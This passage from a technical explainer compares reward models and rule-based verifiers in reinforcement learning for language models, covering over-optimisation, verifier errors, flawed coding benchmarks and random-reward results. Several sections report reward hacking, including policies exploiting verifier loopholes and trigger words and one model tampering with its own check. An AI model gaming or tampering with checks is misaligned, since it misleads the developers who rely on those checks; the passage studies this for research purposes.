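Each $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and each $\beta$ (unrelated to the KL penalty $\beta$) sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. These coefficients differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model and its training set, among other things.

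Under the best-of-$n$ formula, quality peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at $d=\alpha/\beta$. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-$n$, $\log n-(n-1)/n$, relates the distance $d$ to the number of samples $n$. With the illustrative values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the results are as follows.

| Samples per prompt | KL divergence | Distance $d$ | Gain in true quality |
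|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 16 samples. Going from 64 to 1,400 adds only 0.10, and a million samples do about as well as 16. The reward model's own score keeps rising throughout, so it can't be used to detect the peak. Nobody would draw 200 billion samples in practice, but reinforcement learning can move a policy far from its starting point without that many samples.

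### What later work confirms and revises

Later studies agree on the rise and fall but not on a precise curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods such as DPO also over-optimise, even though they have no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates of DPO-style policies well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the data do not determine the exact shape. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

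With real reward models, the quality of the chosen answers can peak at far fewer samples than in the worked example. In PPE's programming test, where running the code shows whether an answer is right, many reward models chose worse answers on average as the number of samples approached 32. When shown pairs of one correct and one incorrect program, some had picked the correct one less than half the time, so more samples gave them more chances to choose a wrong answer.

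In Razin and colleagues' experiments, true quality also levelled off sooner with learned reward models than with the true reward, and sometimes fell. With more accurate reward models, the policy usually reached a given level of quality while moving less from its starting point. So accuracy matters in a long training run, even if variance matters more at the start.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not find an explicit law for its effect. Developers therefore cannot yet use such a law to predict how much further a policy could safely train with twice as many comparisons.

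The gold model is a further limitation because it can share biases with the reward models trained on its labels. If they all favour confident wording, the gold score will rise as the policy becomes more confident, and the experiment will record an improvement. People have such biases too, as the experiments on misleading answers showed, but theirs may be different. The law is best treated as a description of how errors accumulate when the judge is consistent, not as a forecast of how human readers would judge the answers.

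### Safeguards

The KL penalty, the most common safeguard, limits how far the policy moves from its starting point but doesn't control whether the movement is an improvement. If true quality depended only on that distance, as in the formulas, the penalty could affect where on the curve training stops but could not raise the peak. The experiments with a length-only reward suggested that it does help by discouraging repetitive padding. However, it could not make up for a badly matched reward model. When Malik and colleagues used reward models from another family, performance suffered at both penalty strengths they tried.

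Early stopping limits the distance more directly. Researchers commonly make only a few passes through the prompts, and DeepSeek limited how long it trained DeepSeek-R1 on preference rewards. The reward model's score doesn't show when to stop, so early stopping depends on the quality of some outside measure. Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate version of each policy, which they chose by its results on tests with mostly definite answers. For advice or fiction, a developer would need people to compare successive versions.

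An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses the average, or the lowest score for extra caution. This can cancel errors that the models make independently. The gain was small in PPE, where a group of language-model judges agreed with human votes 68.6% of the time and the best single judge 67.7%. Razin and colleagues suggest that ensembles may also help because several reward models are less likely to all give a policy's answers nearly equal scores. They inferred this from their theory and did not test it.

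Members of an ensemble that learned from the same comparisons will share the annotators' biases. Building them from different language models adds some variety, but all five reward models in the earlier study of bias corrections favoured text typical of the same Qwen model, so an ensemble of them would have favoured it too.

Another option is to bound the reward, so that no overrated answer can get an enormous score. A developer might subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, then pass the difference through the logistic function $\sigma$. The reference answer is needed because training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Answers that beat the reference by 1, 3, 6 and 8 points then get rewards of 0.73, 0.95, 0.998 and 0.9997. With a KL penalty of 0.05, the last two rewards are so close that the optimal policy would raise the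 odds of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other by only 4%. This removes most of the incentive to seek extreme scores, which are often errors.

Razin and colleagues' theorem implies that learning slows as the policy improves, because more of its answers score near the upper limit and the variance in their scores shrinks. The slowdown is desirable if the remaining differences are scoring errors, but if they reflect real quality, the policy stops improving too soon and the developer should switch to a better reference answer.

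Collecting new labels on the policy's current answers has the best support, because it improves the reward model where it is used. In Razin and colleagues' table, training the reward model only on the policy's own answers, rather than on none of them, doubled the reward variance and raised accuracy on those answers by 7 points. Accuracy on the public dataset fell by 13 points, so a developer relying on a fixed benchmark would have rejected the more useful model. Reward models that were accurate on the public dataset but weak on the policy's answers trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. A mixture may be the best compromise, since using the policy's own answers for 75% of prompts gave almost as much variance as using them for all prompts, and accuracy on the public dataset was 10 points higher.

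A model rather than people produced these labels, and the answers came from the policy before training. In a long training run, the developer has to keep collecting labels, an expense the other safeguards avoid. New labels also cannot correct annotator bias, such as hurried annotators approving persuasive wrong answers.

### Signs of trouble during a run

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns developers never to evaluate a policy only with the reward model that trained it, and lists measurements with the failure each can reveal. The first four rows of the table below build on that list. The last two draw on Razin and colleagues' results and on the spread of goblins in ChatGPT.

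| What the developer sees | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises, but people no longer prefer the new answers | Over-optimisation | Return to an earlier version and label current answers |
| The policy wins more comparisons, but not against answers of equal length | Padding | Test the reward model for length bias |
| KL divergence climbs quickly while the reward barely improves | The policy is drifting, perhaps into less fluent text | Read the answers that moved furthest and strengthen the penalty |
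| The reward model predicts a 90% preference, but people show 60% | The scores no longer fit the policy's answers | Retrain on new comparisons |
| All answers to a prompt earn nearly the same score | The answers have become alike, or the reward model cannot separate them | Read several answers to the same prompt |
| A word, layout or opening phrase suddenly becomes common | A spurious correlation | Remove the feature from some answers and score them again |

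A steep rise in reward does not by itself show that training is going well. In Razin and colleagues' comparison of public reward models, the inaccurate, high-variance model produced the steepest rise. An easy check is to also score the policy's outputs with a second reward model that plays no part in training. This check is more useful if the second model comes from a different model family and was trained on different comparisons. If the two scores rise together and then diverge, the policy has probably found something that only the training model rewards. If they keep rising together, the policy may still be exploiting a bias that both models share.

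Human comparisons are therefore still necessary, but the number collected limits how small a change they can detect. With 400 blind comparisons between the current policy and the starting one, the margin of error on the win rate is about 5 points. A fall from 60% to 57% between two checks would be too small to detect, while a fall to 50% would probably show. Comparing the current policy with the previous saved version, on the same prompts each time, tests recent changes more directly.

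## Rule-based verifiers: what they check and where they err

A rule-based verifier doesn't need human comparisons, which are expensive to keep collecting. Once a programmer has written the rule, it can score millions of answers at little cost. But the rule covers only part of what makes an answer good, and it can score even that part incorrectly.

### What a verdict establishes

In mathematics, the usual verifier compares final answers. One problem, for example, is to find the probability that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure when each has a one-in-five chance of holding it. The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box. The verifier finds the box, standardizes its contents and compares them with the reference answer, 448/15,625. Some verifiers require identical text, others allow a small numerical difference, and others use algebra software to test whether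 two expressions are equal.

A match shows only that the final answer agrees with the reference, not that the reference is right, that the working supports the answer, or that a student could follow the working. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) describes a language model that was asked to find the distance between two points. The model wrote a short Python program followed by the program's output, although it had no means of running the program. The invented output and the final answer were both correct, and a verifier of this kind checks only the final answer.

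For code, the usual verifier runs unit tests, which call a program with chosen inputs and check the results. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 coding problems from real software projects, such as fixing a function that solves certain equations but misses the solution zero. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a model changes the code without seeing the tests. One set of tests then checks the repair, and another checks that existing features still work. If every test passes, the program behaves as expected on the tested inputs, but it may still fail on others, and the code may be hard to maintain.

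A verifier can also check an explicit constraint, such as a 200-word limit on a bedtime story. A program splits the text at the spaces, counts the pieces and returns 1 if there are 200 or fewer. People might disagree about whether "half-asleep" is one word, but otherwise the result is hard to dispute. The program checks only length, so a 150-word shopping list would also pass.

Even the strictest checkers don't check everything. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, discusses Lean, a system that checks formal proofs. Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem.

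### False negatives and false positives

A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, and a false positive is an incorrect answer that it accepts. For example, a verifier that expects the fraction 448/15,625 may reject 0.028672, even though the two are exactly equal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports this false negative among 500 answers to MATH-500, a widely used set of mathematics problems. Its rule-based verifier wrongly rejected 52 of the answers and wrongly accepted none. A language model used as the verifier wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

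In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based verifiers on problems from four training datasets. GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts, which agreed closely with human judgements on a sample of 1,000. Answers that a verifier accepted were correct more than 99% of the time, but on average the verifiers accepted only 86% of correct answers. They accepted 78% on one of the harder datasets and less than 60% in general science. They also wrongly rejected more correct answers from stronger models, apparently because these models solve more of the problems with complicated answers. A rule may also fail to recognise the same quantity in different units, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

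In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models re-judge 226,000 answers that another common verifier had marked wrong. Both models considered 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common cause of these wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

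The 38.5% isn't directly comparable with Huang and colleagues' 14%, because it is the share of rejected answers that were correct, while theirs is the share of correct answers that were rejected. Suppose a policy gets 80 of 100 problems right and the verifier rejects 14% of the correct answers. It then rejects about 11 correct answers along with the 20 wrong ones, so about 36% of its rejections are mistakes. This share grows as the policy improves, even if the verifier stays the same.

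A verifier's settings can matter as much as the choice of program. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found a configuration that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, so rules can produce false positives as well.

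### How errors change the average reward

Suppose that a policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, and that the verifier has a false-negative rate $f_N$ and a false-positive rate $f_P$. The policy earns a reward of 1 when the verifier accepts a correct answer or wrongly accepts an incorrect one:

$$\mathbb{E}[v]\;=\;(1-f_N)\,p+f_P\,(1-p)\;=\;f_P+(1-f_P-f_N)\,p$$

With $f_N=0.14$ and $f_P=0.01$, the average reward is $0.01+0.85p$. The 14% is the average false negative rate that Huang and colleagues report. The 1% is illustrative, because their 99% figure is the share of accepted answers that were correct, which doesn't give the share of wrong answers that the verifiers accepted.

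A policy that is right 30% of the time earns 0.265 on average, and one that is right 60% of the time earns 0.52. The better policy still earns more, but the difference is 0.255 instead of 0.3, or 85% of its true size. Random errors in comparisons shrink differences between win rates in the same way. The reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt, so the constant 0.01 cancels out and the factor of 0.85 scales what remains.

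If the formula is right, learning should stop when the two error rates add up to 1, and the model should get worse when they add up to more. The experiments that Gupta and Joshi review mostly fit this prediction. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which left 20% of the signal. A Qwen model still improved from about 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. With half the rewards reversed, it learned nothing. However, a Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed, which the formula does not explain.

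Real false negatives also tend to fall on the same prompts. If a verifier can't parse a certain notation, it may reject every correct answer to a prompt, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which all the rewards are zero. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the verifier rejected every answer to 50% of the prompts. When language models rechecked its verdicts, only 35% of the prompts had no correct answer. Verifier errors alone therefore left the policy with no signal from about 15% of the prompts, and these were often the hard ones it could have learned most from.

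Reducing false negatives helps modestly. Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck every answer the rules rejected. This raised the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and added about a quarter to the training time.

### Tests that demand too much or too little

The best-documented errors in unit tests come from benchmarks, where a flawed test makes the measurement less accurate. If a developer used the same test as a training reward, it would train the policy toward the wrong behavior.

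OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. This figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that the model had struggled with. If none of the other 362 problems were flawed, the overall share would be about 16%.

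In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not specify. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for features beyond those described. In the equation-solving problem, for example, the original programmers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only the missing solution.

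OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, judges 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

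Some broken tasks had weak tests, which could accept an incomplete repair. The engineers identified this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, more than the share of sound tasks by either count. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, those models must have passed broken ones amounting to nearly 8% of the benchmark. They may have benefited from weak tests, guessed what strict ones required, or remembered the original repair. In its earlier audit, OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of SWE-bench Verified's repairs or problem details from memory.

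### When the policy seeks out the errors

The formula for the average reward assumes that the false-positive rate stays constant. This is reasonable if the errors are random, because the policy cannot produce more of them. The assumption fails when the verifier accepts a wrong answer because of a feature that the policy can reproduce.

Suppose a verifier has the error rates used above but also accepts every answer with a certain flaw, and such answers are always wrong. The policy's other answers are right 60% of the time and earn an average reward of 0.52, while answers with the flaw earn 1. The table shows what happens as training makes the flaw more common, assuming the other answers get no better or worse.

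| Answers with the flaw | Average reward | Correct answers | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.52 | 60% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.76 | 30% | 72% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 6% | 96% |

The verifier might pass an audit before training, since the audit would find a false-positive rate of only 2%. The incentive to exploit the flaw is also stronger on hard problems. If the policy's ordinary answers are right only 5% of the time, they earn an average reward of about 0.05, while exploiting the flaw earns 19 times as much.

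Gupta and Joshi describe controlled experiments that show the same pattern. Researchers trained policies on arithmetic with verifiers that wrongly accepted any answer containing a chosen trigger word or phrase. With one trigger, the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. With another, it levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it. The damage depended on how often the policy produced the trigger before training and how much using it increased its reward.

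Policies have also found weaknesses that nobody planted. In one set of logic puzzles, the task was to find a general rule, but the verifier checked only whether the policy had classified the given examples correctly. Trained models often listed the classifications without finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. A stricter verifier designed to close this loophole kept the reward in line with true performance. The problem is worse when a policy can alter the program that checks it. In one experiment, a small model ended up tampering with the check in 99.9% of attempts and solving the problem in only 1.2%.

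A policy can also learn to cheat the check by imitating another model's solutions. Researchers first trained six models to imitate example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their true performance only levelled off. Developers therefore need to filter example solutions by whether they solve the task, because those that cheat may also have passed the check.

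False positives don't always lead to this. In another study in the survey, weak programming tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but did not change accuracy on new problems. The false positives did not become more common over 800 steps, so the policy apparently did not learn to produce them.

A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, like a reward model's, is a poor guide to how it will perform in training. Huang and colleagues trained a small language model to recheck rejected answers, and it did this better than the untrained version. But during reinforcement learning, the policy learned to produce patterns that the trained version accepted, and its reward rose and diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts on the same answers. A second scorer not used in training can reveal this divergence, as it can with reward models.

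Repairing the check takes less work than correcting for its errors afterwards. In one set of tool-use tasks, tightening the automatic graders cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks completed. Occasionally using a perfect verifier was less effective in the arithmetic experiments. It prevented the worst collapses only when used on every second training step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. Much of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used one with more than 32 billion parameters.

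Benchmarks have the same weakness. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues showed that a policy's improvement under RLVR is not always due to the verifier. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and replaced the usual reward with increasingly uninformative ones. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500.

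| Which answers earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Those matching the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those matching a label chosen because it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer with something in the box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did, but this result did not hold for most other models. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse when trained on random or deliberately wrong rewards.

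In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can improve a model because GRPO uses clipping, which limits how far each update can change the policy's probabilities. GRPO compares rewards within a group, so without clipping, random rewards should push the policy towards and away from any kind of answer equally on average. In their account, clipping upsets this balance and reinforces whatever the model already tends to do. When they disabled clipping, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains.

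Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28% when it did not. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%. Making the original model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any further training. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from writing code more often rather than from new mathematical ability.

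Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*: the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

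Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these, while random rewards made training unstable. The researchers conclude that the earlier gains came from contamination, not from strength in mathematics. The role of contamination is well supported, but the experiment doesn't rule out a role for mathematical strength. The new problems were long chains of arithmetic, which differ from MATH-500 in more than their novelty, and a habit that helps with one kind of problem may not help with the other.

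They also found that much of the apparent gain came from a low starting point. Before training, the Qwen model did considerably better without the standard chat formatting, and training mostly brought it up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar concern about several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing the reported starting scores with official or standardised results.

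Later work has not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation, hypothesizing that training on uninformative rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) argues that such rewards can also help without contamination. It found that clipping makes a model's answers more uniform, but that this alone does not improve them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained versions of OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of text. Adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem sharply changed the results, so the prompt can affect what a policy learns even when the reward contains no information.

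Each of these explanations may account for part of the effect. Whichever are right, developers have reason to repeat the same training with random rewards for comparison, preferably on more than one model family and on problems written after those models were trained. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards added only 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

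## Choosing between a reward model and a verifier

A reward model can score any answer without a reference, but a policy can learn to exploit its systematic errors. A verifier is more reliable, but it can't provide a reward for most prompts and checks only part of what makes an answer good.

### What each scorer leaves out or adds

Suppose that the true quality of an answer is the sum of a part that a rule can check, $q_c$, and a part that it cannot, $q_u$. A perfect verifier $v$ and a reward model $r$ would then return

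$$v=q_c,\qquad r=q_c+q_u+e$$

where $e$ is the reward model's error. Training on $v$ leaves $q_u$ to chance. Training on $r$ rewards all of the answer's quality, but it also rewards the features behind $e$, such as length or a confident tone, which are often easier for the policy to increase.

For example, suppose a pupil asks for the chance of rolling at least one six with two dice, which is 11/36. One answer reaches 11/36 clearly, another reaches it after a page of muddled working, and a third is beautifully explained but ends with 1/3. A verifier gives them 1, 1 and 0. A reward model might give them 2.4, 0.8 and 1.9. The reward model favours the clear solution over the muddled one, which the verifier scores equally, but it also ranks the wrong answer above the muddled correct one.

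The reward model's error also tends to grow as training moves the policy away from the answers in the comparisons. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{1000}$ possible 200-token answers, so the reward model increasingly has to extrapolate, as Pan and colleagues point out. A rule that checks for 11/36 works the same way even if the policy's style changes.

### Money and computing

Labels are usually the main cost of a reward model. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek avoided most of this cost by having its own language model judge each comparison four times, and it kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. Human labels for those pairs would have cost $110,000, assuming five minutes per pair at $20 an hour. DeepSeek estimated that the computing for the final model cost $82,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour (one graphics processor running for an hour).

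Verifiers don't need comparisons, but someone has to supply problems with reliable answers or tests. *GLM-5* (2026) describes working with annotation companies to write science and mathematics questions, and building more than 10,000 environments in which a program can check a model's work on software and other tasks. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an automated process that built 50,000 such environments from over 15,000 software projects and succeeded in 40% of its attempts. Running the checks also requires hardware. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that one of DeepSeek's clusters manages hundreds of thousands of isolated environments at once, for training and evaluation.

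Using a reward model instead of a rule can add only a little to the compute needed for training. Yin and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy on the same mathematics prompts with each. On eight GPUs, training took 2.6 hours with a rule and 3.0 hours with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, or about 21 and 24 GPU-hours. The length of the run and the size of the policy affect compute far more. Zhang and colleagues used about 384 GPU-hours per run for policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU-hours to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rules alone, and 41,000 more to train its successor, DeepSeek-R1.

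A generative reward model is usually slower than a rule because it writes out its reasoning for every answer. *AgentOmnia* (2026), which trains models to carry out multi-step tasks, calls this computation a main bottleneck. But a rule can be slower when it has to inspect another system. In *GSAR* (2026), which trained a policy to operate a mobile phone, scoring each action with a model took less time than applying rules that repeatedly queried the device. The rules still raised the success rate more, from 26.7% to 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for the model-based reward.

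### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

Comparisons between RLHF and RLVR usually change both the reward and the prompts, because RLHF runs use conversational prompts and RLVR runs use mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin and colleagues separated the two factors as far as possible. In every run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which has had no post-training, using PPO for 15 passes over 5,000 prompts.

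The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions in many subjects with reference answers ("Web"), or open-ended conversation ("Chat"). A rule checked the mathematics answers, and a small language model compared the Web answers with their references. The reward model, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, could score responses to all three kinds of prompt without reference answers.

MATH500 and AIME test mathematics, and AIME is much harder. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test open-ended conversation. In both, a language model compares the policy's answer with one from an older GPT-4 model and picks the better answer. All scores are percentages, and the AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for answer length.

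| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
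| Half mathematics, half Chat | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Half mathematics, half Chat | Verifier, reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half Web, half Chat | Verifier, reward model | 77.6 | 11.4 | 43.6 | 72.9 |

Mathematics scores hardly depended on either choice. On MATH500, training on Chat prompts with the reward model nearly matched training on mathematics with the verifier, although only 4.4% of the Chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The verifier run led by 2.6 points on AIME, but this lead may not be real. Two runs that differed only in random seed were 1.5 points apart on AIME, and when the researchers repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the Chat run led by 15.7% to 13.5%.

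For chat performance, the choice of prompts mattered more than the choice of reward. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on the same mathematics prompts added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. Keeping the reward model but replacing the mathematics prompts with Chat prompts added another 26.9. Two correct solutions to a competition problem differ in few ways that a reader would care about, so the reward model can add little on mathematics prompts. On the more varied Web prompts, switching from the verifier to the reward model added 12.7 points. Chat prompts have no reference answers, so the experiment cannot test them with a verifier, and the effects of prompts and reward cannot be completely separated.

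In the mixed runs, using the verifier for the mathematics half raised MATH500 scores by 2.4 points and lowered AlpacaEval 2 scores by 7.5, compared with using the reward model for both halves. Arena-Hard scores barely changed. Yin and colleagues also trained policies on one reward and then the other.

| First stage | Second stage | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
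| Mathematics, verifier | Chat, reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Web, verifier | Chat, reward model | 80.0 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat, reward model | Mathematics, verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat, reward model | Web, verifier | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

Training first on mathematics with the verifier gave the best mathematics scores of any 4-billion-parameter run. However, these policies had twice as much training as those in the first table, so the order of the rewards may not fully explain the higher scores.

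The two conversation tests give different results for the second stage. Every two-stage policy scored below the Chat run's 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2, but most scored slightly above the Chat run on Arena-Hard. The 61.2% may be unusually high, since the same run had scored 45.1% five passes earlier and two smaller reward models from the same family produced policies that scored about 54%. Arena-Hard is the steadier guide, as all three reward models led to scores between 79% and 82%.

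### How much the result supports

A language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, rather than a person, chose the winners on both conversation tests, and other language models had supplied most of the labels for the reward model. The judge and the reward model may therefore both favor answers that human readers would not, in which case reward hacking would appear as progress in the results.

Yin and colleagues offer two replies. With Arena-Hard's adjustment for length and formatting, the Chat run still led the mathematics run by 77.0% to 62.8%, nearly the same gap as before. They also had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the policies. It too preferred the Chat run, by 40.5% to 32.8% on Arena-Hard and 21.9% to 8.9% on AlpacaEval 2, though the gaps shrank by half or more.

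Neither reply rules out the possibility that language models share the same tastes. The style adjustment does not cover flattery or a confident tone, and the second judge is also a language model. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf judges systematically undervalue expert human writing compared with fluent model prose. Human votes also showed much smaller gains in Frick and colleagues' experiment, although their policies had already been post-trained and so had less room to improve.

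The mathematics result has a different weakness. *Spurious Rewards* showed that Qwen models can improve on MATH500 even with random rewards, and Yin and colleagues did not include a random-reward run for comparison. They did find that the Chat run's gain came mostly from fewer reasoning errors, which fell from 26.6% to 20.0% of answers, while badly formatted answers fell from 1.8% to 0.8%. Better formatting is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but the policy may only have begun to use reasoning abilities it already had, rather than learning them from the reward model.

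Yin and colleagues repeated four of the runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The Chat run raised Arena-Hard from 26.0% to 45.9% and AlpacaEval 2 from 20.8% to 35.1%, while the run on mathematics with a verifier reached only 27.2% and 23.3%. The finding about conversation therefore holds for a second model family, but the finding about mathematics is harder to confirm because MATH500 scores rose by only 3 to 4 points under either reward.

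The Llama run also suggests that much of Qwen's improvement in conversation after training with a verifier may have come from learning to finish its answers. Before training, 25.6% of the Qwen model's Arena-Hard answers hit the length limit. After it trained on mathematics with a verifier, 3.2% did. The Llama model, which had already been through post-training, gained almost nothing in conversation from the verifier.

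The largest reservation about Yin and colleagues' study is its scale. Each of their one-stage runs scored about 61,000 answers, none longer than 3,072 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million answers, which eventually reached lengths of up to 65,536 tokens, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is strong evidence that a rule can support a very long run. Yin and colleagues' study shows only that a reward model can do about as well as a rule in a short run, before over-optimisation has had much time to develop.

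### What DeepSeek did with R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only rule-based rewards. The policy earned one reward for a correct answer and another, weighted equally, for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the process.

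The resulting model reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. It was also weak at writing and general questions. For R1, DeepSeek added training on example answers and a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the intended language. This reward uses a rule to enforce a human preference, and it slightly lowered performance on a coding test.

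In R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, rules continued to score answers to the reasoning prompts, while two reward models scored answers to the general ones. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on the 66,000 comparisons, keeping preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset to limit length bias. It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning behind it, while the safety model scored both the reasoning and the answer.

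This stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 because, it says, more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking. As evidence, it shows a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest, fell. The run shows that optimizing for the reward damaged another ability, but not whether the general answers got better or worse. It also involved only one reward model, so other developers can't assume that 400 steps is the right limit for them. If the batches were the same size as in the earlier stage, the 400 steps still covered about 205,000 answers, more than three times as many as one of Yin and colleagues' runs.

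### Practice in 2026

In reports from 2026, developers still divide tasks between verifiers and reward models, but several replace the scalar reward model with a generative one. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek used rules and test cases where answers are easy to verify, and dropped scalar reward models. For tasks that are harder to verify, it used a generative reward model that judges answers using rubrics. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and to write at the same time. DeepSeek says this works better and needs few human labels. Because the policy judges its own answers, it may miss the mistakes it is most inclined to make.

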